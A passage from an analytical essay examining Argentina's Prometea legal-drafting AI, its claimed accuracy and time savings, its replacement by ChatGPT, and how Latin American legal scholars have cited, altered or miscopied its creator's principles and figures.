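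Independent measurements of Prometea are hard to find. The Inter-American Development Bank's 2020 report, *PROMETEA*, presents the system as an example of how AI can raise productivity in the justice sector. The bank's 2024 study, by Estevez and colleagues, looks at automation more broadly through 12 case studies from nine countries and regions. It covers benefits, risks such as worse decisions and loss of public trust, and what an institution needs before it automates. The researchers drew on interviews with officials, and Corvalán is the only person from Argentina's government whom they thank by name. Such interviews are good evidence of how an office organised a change but weak evidence of how often its software is right.

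Prometea still very likely saved some time, since a program that fills in standard documents should be faster than a person who retypes them. Corvalán's claim of 99% fewer typing errors is also plausible, because less text is retyped by hand. It remains uncertain how much time the system saved and whether people waiting for a decision got one sooner.

### Trials in other institutions

Corvalán lists several other bodies that used or tried Prometea. At the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, it prepared notifications in the court's four official languages. At the city's civil registry, he writes, it cut the time needed for a year's corrections, about 6,000 of them, from eight months to two. He describes these uses as a mix of applications and proofs of concept (short trials to see whether an idea works), but doesn't say which is which.

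Corvalán's most dramatic claim is about Colombia's Constitutional Court, which receives about 2,700 *tutelas* (petitions to protect fundamental rights) a day and has to pick out the urgent ones. According to Corvalán, Prometea cut the time for this selection from 96 days to two minutes. He doesn't say how many petitions the comparison covers, or how many urgent ones the program missed. A missed petition could come from someone who needs medical treatment, so the number missed matters more than the speed. *IA e inclusión*, a report by the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, describes Prometea's work at the court as a proof of concept, which its promoters presented at a university event in early 2019. The report itself is about a later system, PretorIA.

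### Does Prometea meet Corvalán's own principles?

Corvalán wrote in 2020 that all of Prometea's algorithms are traceable and that it never uses a black box, meaning an algorithm whose path to a result nobody can reconstruct step by step. This claim is believable for keyword matching. In the traffic application, the chatbot shows the user the main patterns behind its answer, for example that the victim's fault broke the causal link. A judge can check those patterns against the case file, whereas Eric Loomis had no comparable way to check his COMPAS score.

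The principle that developers may not validate their own system is a bigger problem. Corvalán proposes it in the same article where he says "we" will spend September and October 2017 validating the predictive model. His team also carried out the 2020 tests. He names no outside validator, and neither do the Oxford Institute or Böhmer and colleagues in their accounts of Prometea. Because the principle is limited to matters such as liberty and health, he could argue that it doesn't apply to an opinion on a housing claim, but that wouldn't exempt everything Prometea did. Apolitical's *Prometea* lists probation for drunk driving among its uses, and Cohen reports that the office kept it for cases of gender and domestic violence.

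Outsiders would also have trouble checking the claim of traceability, because none of these accounts cites public code, training data or test results. Corvalán says in a footnote that the software and its data sit on a server outside the organisation that uses them. He presents Prometea as the work of the prosecutor's office and UBA IALAB, the University of Buenos Aires's AI laboratory, while the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice names a private company, ZTZ Tech Group, as its creator. His principle of maximum access also applies to contractors, so the company's role would not justify secrecy. The institute adds that prosecutors must review Prometea's findings but need not declare that they used it, so people may not know that a program shaped an opinion and would then have no reason to ask for an explanation.

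### From Prometea to ChatGPT

Böhmer and colleagues report that each new category of case required intensive retraining and adjustment, which raised doubts about whether Prometea could grow. Keywords chosen for housing cases, for example, are of little use in a dispute about wages. The drop in accuracy when the traffic model moved from the province to the city was an early sign of the same weakness. In 2024 Prometea's developers began gradually replacing it with generative AI, including ChatGPT.

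Since May 2024, Corvalán's office has used ChatGPT in public employment cases about pay. Staff upload the case documents, according to a report by the news site Rest of World, excerpted in The Living Library. ChatGPT then suggests a category from a catalogue of templates and writes a draft. Corvalán told Rest of World that "we have become editors." By November 2024 the office had used ChatGPT in 20 cases, the figure Böhmer and colleagues still gave in April 2026. According to the office's own studies, drafting took about ten minutes instead of an hour.

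The routine is much the same as in 2017, with a template, a draft and a human check. But ChatGPT fails two of Corvalán's conditions from 2018, because its source code is closed and nobody can trace step by step how it reaches an answer. It also raises a new privacy problem. Cohen quotes Lucas Barreiro, a data protection specialist, who warns that sharing sensitive information with such a tool could have considerable legal consequences.

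UBA IALAB published guidelines for this kind of use in late 2023, according to *Resultados Programa Piloto IA generativa* (Poder Judicial de Mendoza, 2025), a provincial judiciary's report on a pilot that built on the laboratory's tests. The full text, *Guía de directrices para el uso de ChatGPT e IA generativa* (Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues), discusses the limits of language models and then lists possible uses in the courts. A summary, *Directrices de uso de la IA generativa de texto y ChatGPT* (Corvalán, Sánchez Caparrós and colleagues, 2024), states the aim as responsible, ethical, appropriate and diligent use. The 2018 ban on black boxes concerned which systems the state may use at all, while the guidelines accept the system and focus on how people use it.

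One can partly reconcile the two. A pay claim might not affect health, liberty, equality or security, and keeping Prometea for gender violence would fit a policy of using the traceable system where the stakes are highest, though Cohen doesn't give that as the reason. A draft opinion is also easier to check than a risk score, because a lawyer can compare its arguments with the file and the law. But Corvalán's 2018 text also extends its transparency rule to "other fundamental rights", which could easily include a worker's pay, and it makes no exception for drafts. The written arguments also may not be what led the model to choose one template over another. If Corvalán now thinks that careful review by a lawyer can make up for an untraceable system, the 2018 principle needs rewriting, and the same reasoning would also help justify using the neural network that reads X-rays.

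The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that several Argentine provinces and the City of Buenos Aires have since adopted protocols for generative AI, all of which forbid judges to delegate decisions to it. In June 2026, according to La Nación's *Freno a los “jueces algoritmos”* (2026), the high court of Buenos Aires Province drew up rules that bar AI from issuing judgments or weighing evidence. Those rules would probably still allow a program to sort signed judgments, as Prometea did in the province in 2019, but they would bar one that worked out from the evidence whether a victim had caused the accident.

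## How have Latin American legal scholars used the article?

Corvalán has published much of the same material more than once, so scholars can cite the 2017 *La Ley* version, the 2018 journal article, a 2019 book chapter about Prometea's results or the 2020 paper in English. Four papers from Argentina, Mexico and Chile discuss Prometea, and some repeat ideas that also appear in the 2018 article, but none lists it as a source. These are too few to show how often other scholars cite the article. They are better evidence of which ideas and figures other lawyers have repeated, and with what changes.

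Two of the papers are Argentine. Minaggia (2023), in *La inteligencia artificial en el derecho penal*, asks whether predictive algorithms in criminal cases threaten equality, the right to a defence and the right to an impartial judge. She works for the public defence service, so she looks at a prosecutor's software from the defence's point of view. Ávila Paz de Robledo, in *Proceso judicial digital e inteligencia artificial* (accepted for publication in November 2023), asks how courts can use AI without harming due process.

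*Regulación de la IA en el proceso judicial* (Mexico, 2025), by Pérez-Pacheco, compares the use and regulation of AI in the courts of five Latin American countries. *¿Puede una IA ser su Señoría Ilustrísima?* (Chile, 2025), by Gajardo González, Quimbayo Ocampo and Domínguez Huencho, examines how AI affects the administration of justice and whether it could replace a judge.

| Paper | Country | Text by Corvalán it cites | What it uses |
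|---|---|---|---|
| Minaggia | Argentina | *La Ley* version and 2019 chapter | A definition of algorithms, an account of Prometea and the 96% figure |
| Ávila Paz de Robledo | Argentina | None for the principles | Five legal principles, almost word for word |
| Pérez-Pacheco | Mexico | 2020 paper | The 96% figure and the time saved in Colombia |
| Gajardo González and colleagues | Chile | None | Prometea as an example, from a development bank's report |

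### Five principles without their author

The closest match with the 2018 article is in Ávila Paz de Robledo's section on due process. She lists the principles of prevention and precaution, algorithmic self-determination, transparency with the impartiality of the validator, maximum access, and non-discrimination. The wording is nearly Corvalán's, but she gives no source for it there. Earlier in her paper, she quotes just the list from Diego Robledo, who gave a paper at a national congress of procedural law in Mendoza in September 2022. She writes that Robledo was paraphrasing Álvaro Pérez Ragone, and she does not mention Corvalán in this attribution. The wording could also come from the *La Ley* version, which has a section on the same principles.

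Some odd phrases in Ávila Paz de Robledo's text suggest that Corvalán's principles were translated into another language, perhaps French, and then back into Spanish. Where Corvalán writes "frente a" (in the face of) possible damage, Ávila Paz de Robledo has "cara a cara de", an unnatural phrase in Spanish that would be a literal translation of the French *vis-à-vis de*. Corvalán's "diseño" (design) has become "concepción", like the French *conception*.

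The cuts matter more than the missing credit. The precautionary principle no longer includes the four conditions that would forbid a system, and traceability is missing from the list. The impartiality of the validator still has a heading, but the text under it warns against black boxes and omits the rule that developers may not validate their own work, so a reader would have to guess what the principle requires.

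That rule would have been useful for one of Ávila Paz de Robledo's examples, DACIA, a program that checks tax-collection claims in the province of Córdoba and drafts the order admitting them. The province's judiciary built it with private contractors, and its high court ended the pilot in August 2022 and approved further use. She reports that DACIA had handled more than 80,000 claims, but gives no error rate and mentions no outside check.

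Corvalán rules out black boxes in health, liberty, security and other fundamental rights, and her version also adds "justice" to the list. A pay dispute is a matter of justice, so her wording would rule out his office's current use of ChatGPT to draft opinions.

Minaggia quotes Corvalán's definition of an algorithm and credits the *La Ley* version. Ávila Paz de Robledo uses almost the same sentence without a source. The similar wording is weaker evidence here that she used the article, because Corvalán himself refers readers to Pedro Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* at this point, and she may have found the definition elsewhere.

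### *Loomis* and the judge's reasons

Minaggia reports that Wisconsin's highest court upheld the sentence in *Loomis*, a case about a reoffending score calculated with a secret formula. Corvalán leaves this ruling out. Minaggia still sides with the defence on the main issue, the formula's secrecy.

Gajardo González and colleagues write that Loomis did not receive minimum guarantees of defence and due process. Like Corvalán, they do not mention that the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. They also present the case as one in which COMPAS showed racial prejudice, but that finding came from a separate ProPublica study in Florida.

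Corvalán compares such a program to a judge who gives no reasons. The Spanish scholar Jordi Nieva Fenoll, as Ávila Paz de Robledo summarises him, observes that judges often cannot say for certain why they believed a piece of evidence or preferred one reading of the law. He was explaining why courts have been slow to adopt AI, not replying to Corvalán. But his observation could undermine the comparison, because if judges don't know how they reached their decisions either, it seems unfair to demand more of software.

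Corvalán could answer that the law requires judges to give reasons that the parties can compare with the evidence and challenge on appeal, not a history of their thoughts, and that a secret score provides no such reasons. This is a good answer, but it supports his demand for understandable explanations much better than his demand for traceability, because a step-by-step record of a program's operations is closer to a history of thoughts than to a set of legal reasons.

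### Two arguments from equality

Minaggia's strongest objection to predictive algorithms is that they apply standard solutions to people whose cases differ. She relies on the American scholar Bernard Harcourt, who describes a vicious circle in which police stop members of some minorities more often, the records then show more offences in those groups, and a tool that uses the records rates their members as more dangerous. She argues that a judge who follows a biased tool is no longer impartial, and that the tool's apparent objectivity makes the bias harder to see.

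Corvalán also appeals to equality, but to defend prediction. In a passage that Minaggia quotes from the 2019 chapter, he asks the reader to imagine entering into Prometea the number of a file that nobody has read. If Prometea proposes a solution, he writes, there is a 96% probability that the case is substantially identical to an earlier one. He concludes that the office should give the same answer, because a different one would violate equality and legal certainty.

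Equality requires treating similar cases alike and different cases differently, so the dispute is about whether the software detects the differences that matter. Suppose two families ask for a housing subsidy and the lower courts described them in much the same phrases, but one family has a child whose illness makes a shelter unsafe. A keyword search could easily propose the same opinion for both. A prosecutor would notice the problem by reading the file, but may read it less carefully when a finished draft is already available.

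Even if Prometea were right in 96% of past cases, it could be much less likely to be right about a particular new case, especially an unusual one. People with unusual cases also lose the most from a standard answer.

Minaggia largely exempts Prometea from this criticism, though she could have applied it. She first describes how the system used earlier decisions of the city's highest court to predict whether a person's situation justified a housing subsidy, but in her conclusion she writes that it does not predict results at all. The contradiction seems to come from a press investigation she cites. It found that Prometea automates repetitive work in criminal cases, such as drink-driving files, without predicting the outcome, and she extends this finding to the whole system. She also accepts the statement by the prosecutor's office that Prometea is traceable, and notes that staff review its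 drafts.

If her description of the housing work is right, her objections apply there too. They are weaker than they are against COMPAS, because the prosecutor only advises the court. But she points out that the court can use information Prometea has processed, so an error in the draft could end up in the judgment.

Gajardo González and colleagues argue that AI should only support the people who decide cases, not replace the judge, because judicial decisions take prudence and a sensitivity to human complexity that AI cannot fully replicate. Corvalán could accept this, since a prosecutor signs every opinion that Prometea drafts. The harder question is how much the prosecutor has to do. The Chilean paper describes a prosecutor who "only" has to review the document and make any corrections. It treats this as an acceptable division of labour but doesn't examine how often prosecutors change the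 drafts.

Other Argentine scholars are closer to Corvalán on automation. Andrea Meroi, whom Ávila Paz de Robledo quotes, thinks automation suits short procedures with few possible outcomes, such as tax collection, traffic fines and urgent claims for health care. She adds that it requires enough past cases to find patterns and to test how often the program is right. Corvalán's trial on 18 traffic files would hardly meet this condition.

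The conclusions of the 2022 congress in Mendoza took a similar view. They described AI as an auxiliary tool for documents or data that are at least 80% repetitive, and named drafting legal opinions as a possible use. They also called for the courts' algorithms to be "white boxes", whose logic people can inspect. These conclusions support both Corvalán's project and his objection to black boxes, although they don't mention him. The 80% threshold is less convincing, because the congress attributed it to Pareto's law, the rule of thumb that a small share of causes produces most effects. That rule has no bearing on how similar cases must be before a machine may draft the answer.

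### How the figures changed

None of the four papers credits the 2018 article with the 96% figure, which it doesn't contain. Pérez-Pacheco correctly cites the 2020 paper for the figure, but changes its meaning to Prometea's precision in identifying patterns and generating rulings. In the 2019 chapter, it was the probability that two cases match, and in the 2020 paper, it was the rate of success in predicting a solution. Such changes are hard to avoid because Corvalán himself describes the figure inconsistently.

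Minaggia also quotes a 2023 description of Prometea by the prosecutor's office, which gives a success rate of 90% or more. This probably explains why some writers give 90% and others 96%. She reproduces the office's other numbers without testing them, even where her sources differ. For example, the office says that drafting the terms of a public contract took two hours before Prometea, while the Inter-American Development Bank's 2020 report gives 90 minutes.

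Pérez-Pacheco makes a more serious mistake about Colombia. She writes that the Constitutional Court adapted Prometea under the name Pretoria and cut the time for resolving cases by 90%, from 96 days to two minutes. The 2020 paper, which she cites for this, makes the claim about selecting urgent petitions, which the court still had to decide, and about a trial of Prometea rather than the later system. The percentage is also wrong, because a fall from 96 days to two minutes is a cut of more than 99.9%.

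Some of the borrowed figures reflect well on Prometea. Minaggia quotes the development bank's finding that the office signed 901 opinions in 2019 and prepared 459 of them, or 51%, with Prometea. The office used the system much more that year than the total of 658 cases between 2017 and 2020 would suggest. Corvalán had hoped to pass half by the end of 2017, so the office reached his target about two years late.

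The same passage helps explain the savings that other writers report in days. An opinion took 18 minutes on average with Prometea and 72 without it, and the bank's researchers applied such savings to 1,000 files, the office's estimated workload for a year. They state that the time saved is entirely staff time, not waiting time, yet conclude that citizens' cases end significantly sooner. This doesn't follow, because saving 54 minutes of drafting makes little difference to a case that lasts for months, unless the file would otherwise have waited a long time for someone to draft the opinion.
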